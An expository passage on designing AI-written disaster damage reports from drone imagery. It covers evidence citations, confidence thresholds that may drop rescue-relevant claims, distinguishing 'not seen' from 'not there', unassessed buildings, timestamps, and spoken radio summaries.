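Li and colleagues built a system whose reports cite their evidence. Specialised vision tools first outline buildings, roads, water and other features in images taken before and after a disaster. A language model writes short claims and links each one to the outlines that support it. The same model then re-examines the original images and gives each claim a confidence score. The software discards claims that score below 0.7, and the final report cites the rest by number.

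One flood report includes the claim that a body of water grew to about 2.2 times its earlier area. The citation leads to two outlines of the water, covering 79,039 pixels before the flood and 173,648 after it, so a reader can easily check the claim and see whether the outlines follow the real shoreline.

The full system scored 2.87 out of 5 for describing damage, much better than the 1.88 its language model scored alone, but still mediocre. About 95% of its reports on Wang and colleagues' images contained at least one of these citations, but that doesn't measure how many citations supported their claims. Because the same model writes and checks the claims, it may also approve its own mistakes.

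Discarding doubtful claims can also hide a person who needs rescue. If the model gives "a person is on the roof" a confidence of 0.6 and the software removes the claim, the crew never learns that someone may be there. A rescue report should keep such claims and mark them as unconfirmed, as it would detector flags that no one has reviewed.

The system writes its advice from the finished description, without new evidence from the images. Li and colleagues say this prevents the model from inventing damage to justify its advice. But if the system describes an explosion as a tsunami, its advice will probably be for a tsunami. The report should therefore keep advice separate from observations and list the observations that support each recommendation.

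### "Not seen" and "not there"

"No people on the bridge" can mean that the camera had a clear view of an empty bridge or that branches hid half of it, and a crew needs to know which. Diba and colleagues' annotations make a similar distinction. If a phrase in a caption has no matching region in the image, they record why, for example that the phrase describes an absence or that the object is not visible.

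A report on the bridge could look like this:

| Subject | Finding | Evidence | Image time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near end of the deck | Seen: dry | Marked area in image 12 | 18:42 |
| Vehicles on the deck | Not there | Whole deck visible in images 12 to 14 | 18:42 |
| Road at the far end | Not seen | Trees hide it | 18:42 |
| Ground under the piers | Not seen | Camera pointed straight down | 18:42 |
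| Passable by car | Unconfirmed | Six of ten answers said yes; far end not seen | 18:42 |

The software should write "not there" only if the camera covered the whole place in enough detail to show the object. One clear image may be enough to rule out a car on an open bridge, but it is rarely enough to rule out a person under trees.

Damage totals should separate buildings with a known damage level from buildings without one, as Tehrani and colleagues' reference reports do, so that missing data does not count as "no damage". Suppose a drone photographs 200 houses, but smoke hides 50 of them and the model finds damage to 30 of the rest. If the report says "30 of 200 houses damaged", the commander may assume that the other 170 are sound. It should say "30 of 150 assessed houses damaged, 50 not assessed", so that the commander knows to send another flight over the remaining 50.

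The report must give the time when the drone took the picture, because the text may be written much later. If the water was 40 cm below the deck at 18:42 and has since risen by 1 cm a minute, it is only 12 cm below the deck at 19:10, so a report written then that gives the 18:42 distance as current is wrong. The display could show the age of each statement and mark it as out of date after a time limit that the commander sets for the type of emergency.

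Words such as "appears" and "likely" are a poor guide to uncertainty, because a language model can produce them out of habit. A reason for the uncertainty, such as "far end hidden by trees", is more useful than a vague word or an uncalibrated percentage such as "70% confident", because the operator can act on it, in this case by flying round to the other side.

Many crews will hear the report over the radio and never see the table or the marked images, so the spoken version should begin with whatever could change their decision: "Far end of the bridge not seen. Do not drive across until someone has checked it."
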